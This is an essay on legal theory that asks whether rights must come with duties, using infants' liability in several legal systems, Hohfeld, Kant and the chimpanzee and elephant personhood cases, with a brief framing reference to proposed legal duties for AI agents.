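# Rights without duties: infants, rivers and ecosystems, and what they imply for legal duties on AI

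## Two meanings of the claim that rights and duties go together

Lawyers describe legal relationships between people mainly in terms of rights and duties. A tenant has a right to stay in her flat and a duty to pay the rent. Her landlord has a right to the rent and a duty to leave her in peace. Most adults have many of both, and many people have concluded that the two must go together, as in the slogan "no rights without duties".

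Some holders of rights don't seem to have duties. A newborn baby has a right not to be injured and can own a house, but nobody expects her to keep a promise or puts her on trial. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to Nature. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a person in law, although the statute also gives the river duties and liabilities. If something can have rights without duties, then perhaps something else could have duties without rights. Some legal scholars have proposed this for AI agents (software systems that act in the world with little supervision).

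That inference is harder to assess than it looks, because the claim that rights and duties go together has two meanings. One, *correlativity*, is that a right in one party always comes with a duty in some other party. The other, *same-holder pairing*, is that whoever has rights must also have duties, and vice versa. Correlativity is close to true by definition, whereas same-holder pairing is a substantive claim about who may have rights or duties, and babies are at least an apparent problem for it. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both claims are true in ordinary adult life.

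### One relation with two ends

The standard account of correlativity comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's article *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Hohfeld complained that judges and scholars used the word "right" for different things. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki gives an example in *Legal Personhood* (2023). Jane has a "right" to look at her neighbour's garden from her house, but the neighbour is free to block the view with a tall fence. Jane is permitted to look, but nobody has a duty to keep the view open for her. Hohfeld called such permissions privileges and wanted to distinguish them from rights proper.

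Hohfeld used duty to identify rights in the strict sense. He observed that even people who use "right" as loosely as possible think of duty as its "invariable correlative". For example, if X has a right that Y stay off a piece of land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off it. Hohfeld treats the right and the duty as equivalent, a single legal relation that can be described from either party's side. He suggested the word "claim" for a right in this strict sense, and later writers speak of a *claim-right*, a right that someone else do something or refrain from it.

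If X has a claim-right against Y, we can infer what Y must do, but nothing about what X must do for Y or anyone else.

Let R(a, b, p) mean "a has a claim-right against b that b do p", and let D(b, a, p) mean "b has a duty to a to do p". Correlativity is the thesis that R(a, b, p) holds exactly when D(b, a, p) holds. Same-holder pairing is the thesis that everyone who has a claim-right also has a duty, and everyone who has a duty also has a claim-right. Suppose a world has two parties, a and b, and a single claim-right, R(a, b, p). Correlativity requires only that D(b, a, p) also hold. Then a has a right but no duty, and b has a duty but no right. Correlativity holds in this world but both halves of same-holder pairing fail, so correlativity does not entail same-holder pairing.

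An inheritance makes the same point with people in it. A grandmother dies and leaves £10,000 to her six-month-old granddaughter. Her will names a solicitor as trustee, which means that he holds the money but must use it for the child's benefit, and he must hand it over when she turns eighteen. The child has a claim-right against the solicitor that he do so. His duty to her is that same relation from his end. If he spends £3,000 of the money on a car, he wrongs her and must make it good. However carefully one goes through the arrangement, no duty of the child's turns up. She promised nothing, and the gift had no price. (Hohfeld opened his article with trusts but put off their analysis to a later one, so this is his pair of terms applied to a trust and not a case of his own.)

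The solicitor no doubt has rights too, perhaps including a right to claim his expenses from the fund, but none of them follows merely from his duty to the child.

The child who inherits £10,000 might still owe something if a statute taxed her or somebody with authority signed a contract in her name. But that duty would come from the statute or the contract, not from the inheritance. Hohfeld called the facts that create or end a legal relation *operative facts*. For a contract, his list includes an offer, an acceptance and the age of both parties. The child's right to her inheritance depends on different facts, starting with her grandmother's will.

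Rights and duties vary independently even when one person has both. In another of Hohfeld's examples, X owns a salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X now has a duty to Y not to eat the salad, but he still has a right that Y leave it alone, because the contract ended only X's own freedom to eat it.

If every duty has a corresponding claim-right, creating a new bearer of duties also creates new rights, but those rights belong to the parties the duties protect. A rule that forbids the solicitor to spend the child's money gives the child a right. Not every duty clearly has a corresponding right. For example, it isn't obvious to whom a driver owes the duty to carry a licence. Either way, correlativity alone doesn't give the duty-bearer a right of its own.

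### Kant's four kinds of being

Same-holder pairing therefore needs other support, and Immanuel Kant offers some. In the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he remarks in passing that rights and duties refer to each other, which is roughly correlativity. He soon turns to a different matter, sorting the beings with whom a human might stand in a legal relation by whether they have rights, duties, both or neither.

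| What the being has | Kant's example | Does a human stand in a legal relation to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both rights and duties | Human beings | Yes |
| Neither | Beings without reason | No, because they cannot put anyone under an obligation |
| Only duties | Slaves and bondsmen | No, because they would be humans without legal personality |
| Only rights | God | No, at least within philosophy, because God is not an object of possible experience |

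Kant held that a real relation of right and duty exists only between humans, which is close to the purest form of same-holder pairing.

It would be easy to misread the table as a census. The label that Kant puts on the three failing cases is *vacat*, "it is vacant", and what he means is that no legal relation of that sort exists. He is not denying that there are beings without reason. Nor was he denying that there were slaves. European colonies ran on slavery in 1797, so his entry for beings with only duties can hardly be a report on the law of his day. He was describing what right allows. (He was not wholly consistent about it, since he accepted enslavement as a punishment for crime.)

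A reason for that entry comes a little later in the same work, where Kant says every human is born with an equality: others may not bind a person to more than that person could bind them to in return. If he is right, a human who has duties but no rights is wronged. This is a serious moral argument, but it doesn't rest on the meaning of "right" or "duty". A legal code that gave some humans duties and no rights would be monstrous without being self-contradictory. Kant also ties the equality to humanity, by which he means the freedom of a rational being more than membership of a species, so extending it to anything nonhuman takes a further argument about whether it is free in his sense.

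Slave law came close to imposing duties on people who had no rights. Kurki reports that slaves in the American South before the Civil War were non-persons for most purposes, yet courts could prosecute them as persons for crimes. They still had some rights, because they could appeal against their convictions. Roman slaves could own property if their masters permitted it. These legal systems imposed many duties on slaves and gave them very few rights, but the examples don't establish whether a system that imposes duties on people must also give them some rights.

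Kant's category of beings with only rights is the more awkward one here, because it contains only God. A six-month-old with a trust fund is usually described as having rights and no duties, and she is clearly within possible experience. Kant does not mention infants in this passage. Either his table is incomplete or the usual description of infants is wrong.

### Legal persons and guardians

A company can sue and owe money, and so can a baby. Both are *legal persons*, meaning entities that the law treats as able to have rights, duties or both in their own name. The term does not imply a mind or a personality. Calling a company a person mostly means that when it borrows from a bank, for example, the company is the debtor and its shareholders are not.

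The "or both" in the definition matters. Kurki sets out several rival definitions, and two of them differ by a single word. On one, X is a legal person if X has rights *or* duties. On the other, X must have rights *and* duties. A writer who picks the "and" version has built same-holder pairing into the definition. It then follows from the definition alone that an entity without duties isn't a legal person, though this will look like a discovery. Kurki points out that if infants cannot bear legal responsibilities, the "and" version implies that they are not legal persons, a conclusion he finds unpalatable. Under a further definition, dominant in continental Europe, a legal person is anything with the legal *capacity* to have rights, and infants easily meet it.

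Kurki thinks all of these are too simple. He treats legal personhood as a bundle of particular rights and duties, much as lawyers often treat ownership, so an entity can have most of the bundle but not all of it. He can then describe a slave as a person when on trial and a non-person the rest of the time, and divide legal persons into active and passive. A sane adult is an active legal person, who runs her own affairs and answers for what she does. An infant is a passive one. Others administer her rights, and nobody holds her responsible for her actions.

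A passive legal person needs a *guardian*, a human or an office that acts in law for an entity that cannot act for itself. (Kurki's word is "representative".) If someone injures the baby, her guardian can sue, but the guardian sues in the baby's name and the compensation belongs to the baby. The solicitor has a different job. As trustee, he holds the £10,000 himself and has duties to the child about it, whereas a guardian uses the child's rights against people like the solicitor. One adult can do both jobs, but he is then poorly placed to enforce the child's rights against himself.

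### Owing, performing and paying

Once a guardian is involved, "she owes nothing" becomes unclear, because a duty has three roles that different parties can fill.

*Owing* a duty means bearing it in law, *performing* it means carrying it out, and *paying* means supplying the assets that can be claimed if it is breached. Suppose a clerk at a bakery company orders flour from a miller on the company's credit. The company owes the price, and the clerk does not. The clerk performs the duty by sending the bank transfer. If no transfer arrives, the miller can recover the money from the company's bank balance but not the clerk's.

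An ordinary adult debtor owes the debt, performs the duty and pays the money, so there is little reason to distinguish these three roles. With a baby, different people can fill them. Kurki imagines an infant, Mari, who is party to a contract, and writes that her representative has to see to any duties the contract puts on her. Mari then owes the debt, and the representative performs the duty. If the money comes out of Mari's inheritance, she also pays. If her parents guaranteed the debt, they may end up paying instead.

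These roles are easy to confuse, even in careful writing. Kurki allows in his prose that Mari may incur contractual duties. But his accompanying table lists the capacity to bear contractual duties among the features of *active* subjects, the adults who make contracts for themselves, which would seem to exclude Mari. The two passages are consistent if "incur" in the prose means owing a duty and "bear" in the table means performing it in person. Otherwise, they seem to contradict each other on whether babies can have duties at all.

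Someone who insists that babies have no duties may therefore mean only that nobody expects a baby to perform them. That is true, but it doesn't show that a baby can't owe duties. An entity with no rights could also owe duties, and could perform them if it were able to act. Paying for a breach, however, takes assets. Kurki counts the capacity to own property among the incidents of legal personhood that even infants have, but an entity with no rights at all would own nothing, so somebody else would have to pay when it broke a duty.

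## What infants can claim and what they can owe

Judges and statutes plainly treat infants as having rights, although some theories of rights deny that babies hold any. Whether infants also have duties is harder to say, because the answer differs between contract, compensation for harm, crime, tax and debt. Infants can owe quite a lot in several of these branches of law, even though lawyers who seek legal personhood for animals often cite infants as proof that someone can have rights and owe nothing.

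The word "infant" causes part of the difficulty. In traditional English legal usage it means anyone below the age of majority, which was twenty-one until 1970, so it covers both a newborn and a student who owes his tailor money. Most court cases about harm done by infants involve children old enough to walk and throw things, because newborns rarely do anything they could be sued for.

### Contracts that bind only the adult

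Under Roman law in the time of the sixth-century emperor Justinian, children with a guardian could improve their own legal position without the guardian's authority, but could not worsen it. Boys under fourteen and girls under twelve had a guardian if they had no father in charge of them. They could accept someone else's promise on their own, but needed the guardian's authority to make one in return.

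A sale normally gives each party both a right and a duty. Suppose a ward agreed to sell his horse to a neighbour without his guardian's knowledge. The ward could hold the neighbour to the bargain, but the neighbour had no claim to the horse if the ward changed his mind. This is consistent with correlativity, because the neighbour lacked the right that would correspond to a duty on the ward.

But if the guardian authorised the sale in person when it was made, the ward owed the buyer the horse, like any other seller. Approval given afterwards or by letter had no effect. Roman law therefore treated these children as able to owe things, but stopped them from taking on debts without an adult's judgement.

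English law and the systems derived from it reached a similar result. As a rule, a contract between an adult and an infant binds the adult, but the infant can escape it. A 1931 judgment from Sierra Leone, published by SierraLII, concerned goods that a seller had supplied to an infant for trading. The court held that the seller could not recover the price, even if the infant had lied about his age to get the goods. Infants are generally liable for torts (wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which a court can order compensation), so a cheated seller might try to sue for the lie instead. The court ruled this out too, because an infant is not liable for a tort directly connected with a contract that he is entitled to avoid. Without this limit, the seller could recover the price by suing in tort.

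Without an exception, these rules would be hard on infants as well as sellers, because a shopkeeper who can never recover the price from a child has no reason to supply an orphan with a coat on credit. The law makes an exception for "necessaries", and the best-known case on it is *Nash v. Inman* (1908). A Savile Row tailor sued a Cambridge undergraduate for £145 10s. 3d., the price of clothes supplied over less than eight months, including eleven silk waistcoats. The tailor had to prove that the clothes suited the student's position in life and that the student didn't already have enough. The student's father testified that his son had gone up to Cambridge with plenty of clothes, and the tailor lost.

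If the student had needed the clothes, he would have owed a reasonable price for them, not necessarily the price on the bill. The judges disagreed about why. Lord Justice Buckley thought that an infant could make a binding contract for things he needed. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton thought that the infant's agreement was irrelevant. In his view, the law itself imposed a debt on anyone who received necessaries while unable to contract for them, and enforced it against that person's property. If he was right, age hardly matters, and a pharmacist who supplies medicine to an orphaned baby with a trust fund could have a claim against the baby for a reasonable price.

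### Careless and deliberate harm in American law

A guardian can refuse to approve a child's contract, but that safeguard does not apply when a four-year-old breaks somebody's arm. If the child owes nothing, the injured person may have to bear the loss.

American courts treat a young child's carelessness differently from deliberate acts. Many follow section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which a child under five is incapable of negligence, the tort of harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. The *Restatement* is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body, and its rules bind nobody until a court adopts them.

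The Supreme Court of Utah adopted this rule in *Nielsen v. Bell* (2016). A boy aged four years and nine months threw a rubber dolphin at his babysitter and hit her in the eye. She had previously had a cornea transplant, and she lost all vision in that eye. She sued the boy for negligence and his parents for failing to supervise him, but conceded that she had no evidence against the parents. The court held that the boy was too young to be liable, so she recovered nothing. The judges reasoned that children under five have little ability to foresee harm or control their impulses, and that the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter them.

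About a dozen states draw the age line at seven, and some have no fixed line. New Jersey judges presume that a child under seven cannot be negligent, but the other side may rebut the presumption, according to a model instruction from the New Jersey Courts. In 2010, a New York judge allowed a negligence claim against a four-year-old cyclist. Dorf on Law's *Training Wheels and Hot Coffee* (2010), a comment on a legal blog, points out that finding a four-year-old capable of negligence makes it somewhat less likely that her parents will have to pay. New York parents are generally liable only for their own carelessness, and a child who can look after herself presumably needs less watching.

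A child who harms someone deliberately gets much less protection. In *Ellis v. D'Angelo* (1953), another babysitter alleged that a four-year-old had pushed her violently to the floor, breaking bones in both her arms and wrists. The California Court of Appeal rejected her negligence claim because it thought a four-year-old couldn't foresee that heedless behaviour might hurt someone. But it allowed her claim for battery, the tort of intentionally making harmful contact with another person. A four-year-old may well be able to intend to hit someone, and a California statute made minors liable for wrongs even if they could not know that the act was wrong. The court admitted that this rule might be "startling" but considered itself bound by the statute. It also quoted the justification that liability here is meant to compensate people, not punish them, and that if property must be used up to cover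 a loss, it is fairer to use the wrongdoer's than an innocent person's.

The babysitter could also sue the boy's parents, but only for a wrong of their own. She alleged that they knew he habitually attacked people and hadn't warned her.

*Garratt v. Dailey* shows that the law can hold a young child liable for damages whether or not he can pay them. Brian Dailey, aged five years and nine months, moved a lawn chair just as an arthritic woman was sitting down on it. She fell and broke her hip. In 1955, the Washington Supreme Court held that Brian had committed a battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he didn't want to hurt her. His age mattered only as evidence of what he knew. The trial judge reconsidered, found that Brian did know, and ordered him to pay $11,000. The Supreme Court affirmed that order in 1956.

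The woman's lawyers had also wanted to show the trial court an insurance policy, to prove that money was available. The Washington Supreme Court replied that an infant's liability does not depend on the size of his estate, or on whether he has one. His estate matters only to the person trying to collect. So a five-year-old who owns almost nothing can owe $11,000. The debt was Brian's, and his father appears in the title of the case only as the guardian who conducted the defence.

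### Germany's age bar and its exception for fairness

Section 828 of the German Civil Code, in the English version that LawEuro reproduces, provides that a person under seven "is not responsible for damage caused to another person". Unlike the American rule on negligence, this covers deliberate harm too, so section 828 alone would have protected Brian from liability in Germany.

The next section, 829, limits that protection. A child who escapes responsibility because of age must still pay compensation if four conditions hold: the conduct would have made an older person liable, the victim can't obtain compensation from whoever had the duty to supervise the child, fairness requires payment in view of the parties' circumstances, and the payment leaves the child enough to live on. German courts use the provision sparingly, and the classic reason for using it is that the child is much richer than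 the victim.

In *Garratt*, the Washington case, Brian's assets had no bearing on whether he owed the money. Under section 829, by contrast, a child's wealth helps decide whether she owes anything, so a rich toddler can have a duty to compensate someone when a poor toddler who did the same thing would have none.

### Fault without understanding in France

France once protected small children from liability more fully. According to *Jurisprudence. Ass. Plén., 9 mai 1984*, a short commentary on the website mafr.fr, judges thought that fault required an ability to tell right from wrong, so a very young child could not be at fault. They also made the parents' liability depend on the child's, so a victim could go without compensation because the child was too young, even if the parents had insurance. The commentary presents this as a main reason for the later change in the law, along with a belief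 that children are now more independent and handle more machines and tools.

On 9 May 1984, the Cour de cassation, the highest French court for civil and criminal cases, changed the law in a group of rulings. *Gabillet v. Noye* (1984) concerned a boy who was holding a stick on an improvised see-saw. The see-saw broke, and as he fell, the stick put out his friend's eye. French law makes people liable for damage caused by things in their control, and the court held the boy liable because he had the use, direction and control of the stick. The court said the lower court did not need to ask whether he had any judgement. In *Fullenwarth v. Felten* (1984), a seven-year-old had shot an arrow into another child's eye. The court held his father liable because parents answer for an act of their child that directly causes harm.

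Another of the rulings, *Derguini*, concerned fault in the ordinary sense. A driver had killed a five-year-old girl who ran into the road. The court approved reducing the compensation for her death because she had been at fault, and again held that there was no need to ask whether she could understand the danger. This was harsh on her family, and the French parliament largely ended this result for young road-accident victims the following year, but the court's idea of fault remained.

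American law's capacity rule protects small children when they injure someone, and it also protects their compensation when someone injures them. In the 1920 case of a girl just under five whom a motorist had hit, the Utah court held that her supposed carelessness could not count against her.

CNAPE's *Responsabilité des parents du fait de leur enfant, même non fautif* (2002), a summary of two rulings by the Cour de cassation, explains that French parents are liable for harm their child causes even when the child has done nothing wrong. Only an overwhelming outside event or the victim's own fault can release them. The child can also be liable, as the Cour de cassation (2014) decided in a case about a boy of fourteen who threw methylated spirits at an eleven-year-old in 1991, causing serious burns. A public fund compensated the victim and then claimed the money back from the boy and his parents.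 The boy argued that his parents' liability excluded his own, and the court rejected the argument.

He was thirty-five by the time of the appeal judgment against him. He and his parents owed the fund 56,380.41 euros. His father had repaid 900 euros, in instalments of 30 euros.

### One accident in three legal systems

Suppose Leo, aged four, carelessly rides his scooter into a retired teacher on the pavement. She breaks her hip, and her losses come to 40,000 (in dollars or euros). Leo has 200,000 that his grandfather left him. His parents were walking a few steps behind and supervised him as well as anyone could expect.

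| Where it happens | Does Leo owe compensation? | Do his parents? | Who probably bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American state that follows section 10 | No | No, unless a state statute makes them liable | The teacher |
| Germany | Only as far as fairness requires | Not if they prove proper supervision | The teacher or Leo, depending on the court's view of fairness |
| France | Yes | Yes, without any fault of their own | The parents or their insurer |

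In the American state, the answer changes if Leo steered into the teacher on purpose, because she could then sue him for battery, as the babysitter did in *Ellis*, and collect the 40,000 from his inheritance. In Germany, he would still be too young to be liable, even if he meant to hit her. In France, she might not need to show that he rode badly, because a court could treat him as the keeper of the scooter, as the boy in *Gabillet* was the keeper of the stick. Each member of the family would owe her the full amount, although she could collect it only once.

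The example also involves a duty not to ride into people and a separate duty to pay compensation after hitting someone. Only Leo can perform the first, because his parents can't steer the scooter for him. The second requires no understanding on his part, because a guardian can pay from Leo's bank account. Under American negligence law, a four-year-old cannot breach the first duty, so the second never arises. French law holds children to the first duty even if they can't understand it. German law normally spares a small child both, but section 829 can still impose the second.

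### Crime

Criminal law gives young children their most complete exemption. In England and Wales, a child under ten cannot commit a crime. In Germany the age is fourteen, while French law presumes that a child under thirteen lacks the understanding needed for criminal responsibility. Many children protected by these limits could still owe compensation for the same act.

One reason to treat punishment differently from compensation is that it has a different purpose. The mafr.fr commentary argues that a victim's injury is the same whatever the child's age, which supports compensation, but that punishing the child would not repair it. Another reason is that a guardian can pay a two-year-old's debt with her money, but only the child herself could serve a prison sentence.

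According to the commentary, this doesn't settle every case. Criminal organisations know about the exemption and recruit children because of it, so a rule meant to protect children can expose them to exploitation. This concern applies to twelve-year-old couriers, but it barely applies to babies.

Young children's exemption from criminal liability may remove their duties or only the punishment for breaching them, so "infants have no duties" is one interpretation of it among others. In the 1951 English case *Walters v. Lunt*, prosecutors charged a couple with receiving a stolen tricycle from their seven-year-old son. Because the age of criminal responsibility was then eight, the boy could not commit theft. The tricycle therefore wasn't stolen, and the couple were not convicted of receiving it. Under German criminal law, a child under fourteen acts without guilt, but the act can still be unlawful.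 On that view, the boy would have done something the law forbids but would be immune from punishment.

### Tax and inherited debts

A child can owe tax without doing anything wrong. There is generally no minimum age for income tax, so a baby whose shares pay enough in dividends is the taxpayer, though a parent or guardian fills in the forms. The United States takes the same approach, but may tax a child's investment income at the parents' rate to discourage rich families from moving assets into their children's names.

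British law is unusually explicit about the roles of infant and adult. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, if an infant who owes income tax doesn't pay it, the parent or guardian becomes liable. A guardian who pays can then charge the payment to the child's account. The infant therefore owes the tax and normally bears its cost, while the adult handles the payment and is liable if it isn't made. If same-holder pairing required only that a holder of rights be able to owe something to somebody, an infant with taxable income would satisfy it.

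Inherited debts are potentially more dangerous, because a child can acquire them without doing anything or receiving any benefit. In Rome, an heir took on the dead person's debts along with the property, which helps to explain why a ward needed his guardian's authority to accept even an inheritance that looked profitable. English law avoids most of the problem by paying the dead person's debts out of the estate before the heirs receive anything, so a child may inherit nothing but isn't left in debt.

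German heirs in principle inherit debts, and parents can create debts in their child's name while managing her property. In 1986, the German Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of two girls who had inherited a share in their father's business, which ran up large debts while they were minors. The court held that the law could not let parents burden children with unlimited debts that the children would still owe as adults. Parliament responded with a rule, in force since 1999, that lets a child limit her liability for such debts to the assets she has when she turns eighteen. If she owes 300,000 euros and owns 20,000 at eighteen, the creditors can collect at most 20,000.

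This rule allows infants to owe and to pay but stops the debt from following them indefinitely. The Frenchman who was still liable at thirty-five for what he did at fourteen had no such protection. The German rule would not have helped him either, because his debt came from his own wrongdoing, not from his parents' management or an inheritance.

### How duties arrive with age

Children acquire their duties in stages. In German civil law, a child can be liable for harm from the age of seven, but until eighteen only if she had the insight to recognise her responsibility. Between seven and ten, she is also exempt from liability for accidents involving cars and trains, unless she caused the harm intentionally.

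American law adjusts the content of the duty as well. Once a child is old enough to be negligent, courts normally ask whether she was as careful as other children of her age, experience and understanding, so the same child owes more care at twelve than at six. A Swiss judgment that Omnilex reproduces describes another method, adjusting the degree of responsibility. In an earlier case about nine-year-olds who had been playing with a bow and arrows, the court considered them old enough to recognise the danger and therefore liable, but to a much smaller degree than adults.

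The judges in *Nielsen* disagreed about how to decide when legal responsibility begins. The majority wanted a fixed age because it is predictable and easy to apply, even though some four-year-olds are more mature than some five-year-olds. Testing each child is also difficult because a trial may take place years after the accident, when an older child can't easily say what she understood at four. The dissenting judge thought his colleagues were relying on untested assumptions about child psychology. He cited research suggesting that planning and impulse control begin to develop at about three and that most children have them by eight. He would have exempted children under three completely and presumed incapacity from three to seven, while letting experts argue about the particular child.

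Both sides assumed that duties should depend on abilities. The 1984 French rulings rejected that assumption for compensation, and the usual tax rules were never based on it.

### Two treaties on children's rights

The same difference appears in international law. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) lists children's rights, such as those to life, education and protection from abuse, but has no list of duties that children owe. The corresponding duties fall mainly on governments, with parents responsible for raising the child. The convention mentions children's "evolving capacities", but mainly to describe how parents should guide them as they grow. Under the convention, education should prepare a child for responsible life, and countries should set a minimum age for criminal responsibility.

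Article 31 of the African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child (1990) gives every child responsibilities towards family, society, the state and the international community. Children are to work for the cohesion of the family, respect their parents and elders, help them in case of need, serve their national community and contribute to African unity. The absence of such duties from the UN convention was a drafting choice and doesn't show that children's rights naturally come without duties.

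Article 31 makes a child's duties "subject to his age and ability", and a baby has no ability to serve the nation. The charter also binds states and contains no penalty for a disrespectful child. The committee that oversees the charter has explained that children do not have to fulfil these responsibilities to keep their rights. Article 31 is therefore a weak form of same-holder pairing, in which the same children have both rights and duties but their rights do not depend on fulfilling the duties.

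### Exempt from performing, mostly not from paying

The law excuses infants from performing duties much more consistently than it excuses them from owing or paying. Nobody expects a baby to file a tax return, and if she owes a pharmacist for medicine, her guardian handles the payment. Her exemption from owing is nearly complete in criminal law and strong in contract, but for harm she causes it depends on the country and sometimes on how much money she has. She has no general exemption from paying, although most babies pay nothing because they have no assets. If she does have assets and validly owes something, creditors can usually reach them, subject to limits like the German one at eighteen.

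The popular statement is still partly right. A week-old girl with no property, income or debts has a right that others not injure her, and it's hard to name a duty that she has today. She is a counterexample to same-holder pairing if the thesis is that everyone who has a right also has some duty at the same time. But an inheritance tomorrow could make her a taxpayer by the end of the year, without any change in what she can understand or do. She is therefore not an example of a being that *cannot* have duties.

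## The argument that only those who can bear duties may have rights

In cases about animals, several American courts have relied on a careful version of same-holder pairing, the view that whoever has rights must also have duties. They reasoned that only a being that can bear legal duties may have legal rights, and that a chimpanzee has no legal rights because it cannot bear legal duties. A newborn who has no duties yet doesn't immediately refute this version, because it depends on whether she can bear duties, not on whether she has any now.

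### Tommy's petition

In 2013, an advocacy group called the Nonhuman Rights Project went to court in New York on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him in Gloversville. It asked for a writ of habeas corpus, a court order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Anyone can request it for a prisoner who can't do so himself. The group conceded that Tommy's owners were obeying every statute on keeping wild animals. It wanted the judges to widen the common-law meaning of "person", which courts have developed case by case, to include him.

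In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), five judges of the New York Appellate Division unanimously refused to grant habeas corpus to Tommy, a chimpanzee. They found no case in which a court had granted the writ to an animal, but they didn't treat this as decisive, because the writ has often grown to cover new situations. They refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer in law for what they do, and they held that this incapacity made it inappropriate to give chimpanzees a right to liberty. Tommy's lawyer, Steven Wise, called this ground "unprecedented" in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, objecting that no court had ever required a legal person to be able to bear duties.

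The judges took their main premise partly from social contract theory, the view that society gives its members rights in exchange for their express or implied agreement to accept responsibilities. They cited two articles by the law professor Richard Cupp for this. Cupp (2022), in a brief opposing a later petition for an elephant, notes that rulings against animals in 2014, 2017 and 2019 all cited his work.

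They also cited *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines a person as a human being or as an entity with the rights *and* duties of one. The second meaning requires duties as well as rights, so citing it assumes the conclusion about Tommy. Tommy's lawyers later complained that the dictionary had misquoted a textbook, and that the edition it cited reads "rights or duties". The dictionary also lists "human being" as a separate meaning, so a baby counts as a person whether or not she can have duties. The dictionary therefore doesn't support the idea that every person must be able to have them.

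The opinion adds that courts have always recognised the "correlative" rights and duties of legal persons, but "correlative" is the wrong word for the judges' argument. If Tommy had a right to be free, correlativity would give his owners a duty to release him, without requiring Tommy to owe a duty to anyone.

The decision in Tommy's case bound other judges. In 2015, a Manhattan court ordered Stony Brook University to justify its detention of two chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, the court then declined to decide whether the chimpanzees were persons only because it considered itself bound by the earlier decision.

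### Infants and comatose adults

A baby can't be held accountable for her actions either, at least not in the sense the judges meant. They acknowledged in a footnote that some humans are less able than others to bear duties. But they wrote that human beings "collectively" have a unique ability to bear legal responsibility, so nothing in the decision limits any human's rights. They did not explain why other humans' ability to bear duties should entitle a baby to rights.

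The Nonhuman Rights Project tried again for Tommy and for another chimpanzee, Kiko, this time arguing that infants and comatose patients have rights even though they cannot bear duties. In 2017, a different panel of the Appellate Division answered that these "are still human beings, members of the human community". The panel also gave a reason unrelated to duties. The group wanted to move the chimpanzees to a sanctuary, and the panel thought habeas corpus could not be used merely to change the place of confinement.

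In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery* (2018), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, declined to hear an appeal. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that result, apparently because New York restricts repeated petitions, but he wrote separately to criticize the 2017 panel's reasoning. He wrote that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties, yet everyone accepts that a parent may seek habeas corpus for a baby, and he cited an 1875 New York case about a child. He borrowed the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between moral agents, who can choose to act as morality requires, and moral patients, who can be wronged whether or not they are agents. Fahey concluded that the panel had relied only on the fact that a chimpanzee isn't human.

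He also drew on a brief by seventeen philosophers for evidence that chimpanzees act autonomously. One of them, Fenton (2018), discussed the opinion soon afterwards in *Confronting a manifest injustice*. But Fahey was writing only for himself, he stressed that the court had not ruled on the merits, and his opinion changed nothing for Tommy.

Fahey's premise about infants is too strong. Infants can owe tax and, in some countries, compensation for harm. A defender of the 2014 decision might therefore reply that infants, unlike chimpanzees, do bear legal duties.

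This reply works only if "bear" means the same thing for babies and chimpanzees. It could mean either owing a duty or performing it. If it means owing, a baby can bear duties, because a guardian can fill in her tax return and pay from her account. But a chimpanzee like Tommy could owe tax in the same way. If the law let him own $50,000 and appointed a guardian for him, the guardian could pay tax on the interest. Tommy wouldn't understand any of this, but neither would the baby. The only obstacle is that the law doesn't treat Tommy as someone who can own money, and it would be circular to give that as the reason for not treating him as a person.

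If "bear" instead means perform, neither Tommy nor the baby can bear duties. Most babies do differ from Tommy in that they will learn to keep promises and obey laws, but a baby with a fatal illness or an adult who will never wake from a coma will not. So an individual's own abilities, present or future, can't separate every human from every chimpanzee.

### Cohen's appeal to kind

The philosopher Carl Cohen had offered a fuller version of the footnote's idea in a 1986 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* defending experiments on animals. Cohen held that rights arise only among beings who can understand moral rules and restrain themselves accordingly. He denied that each human must pass this test individually. He argued that humans are a kind of being with the capacity for moral judgement, and that someone who lacks it because of age or illness is still a being of that kind. Animals,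 in his view, belong to kinds that never had it.

Cohen's appeal to what is natural to a being improves on "collectively", since humans can also build airports collectively, and no baby gains anything from that. Something has gone wrong with an adult human who can't make moral judgements, but not with a chimpanzee who can't.

His critics replied that rights belong to individuals, so they must depend on the individual's own features. James Rachels, in *Created from Animals* (1990), imagined a chimpanzee that learned to read and speak well enough to follow university lectures. It would be strange to turn him away because other chimpanzees can't read. Nathan Nobis made a similar point in 2004 with the reverse case, noting that a student who fails every test does not pass the course just because her classmates did.

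Cohen also has to say which kind counts, because every individual belongs to many. The baby is a human and Tommy is a chimpanzee, but both are great apes and mammals. Some great apes, namely humans, can make moral judgements, so if the relevant kind is "great ape", Tommy qualifies for rights. If it is "human under one year old", the baby does not. Cohen would no doubt say that species is the natural choice, and that we can tell from it what a healthy adult can do. Even if that is right, he has to explain why a fact about healthy adults gives rights to an individual who will never be one, and the capacity for duties does not explain this by itself.

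Looking to groups also has a more practical defence. The law often uses a fixed line instead of an individual test, as when the Utah judges exempted every child under five from negligence. Testing humans for their fitness to have basic rights would be far worse than testing a child's foresight, because it would frighten disabled people and their families, and governments might abuse it. That is a very good reason to give every human rights, but not a reason to limit rights to humans, since a state could protect all humans without any test and still protect chimpanzees.

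### Happy the elephant

In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had the chance to decide a question it had left open in 2018. The Nonhuman Rights Project argued that Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years, could have a right to liberty even if she was incapable of duties. The court ruled against her by five votes to two, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn't a person, court rules* (2022).

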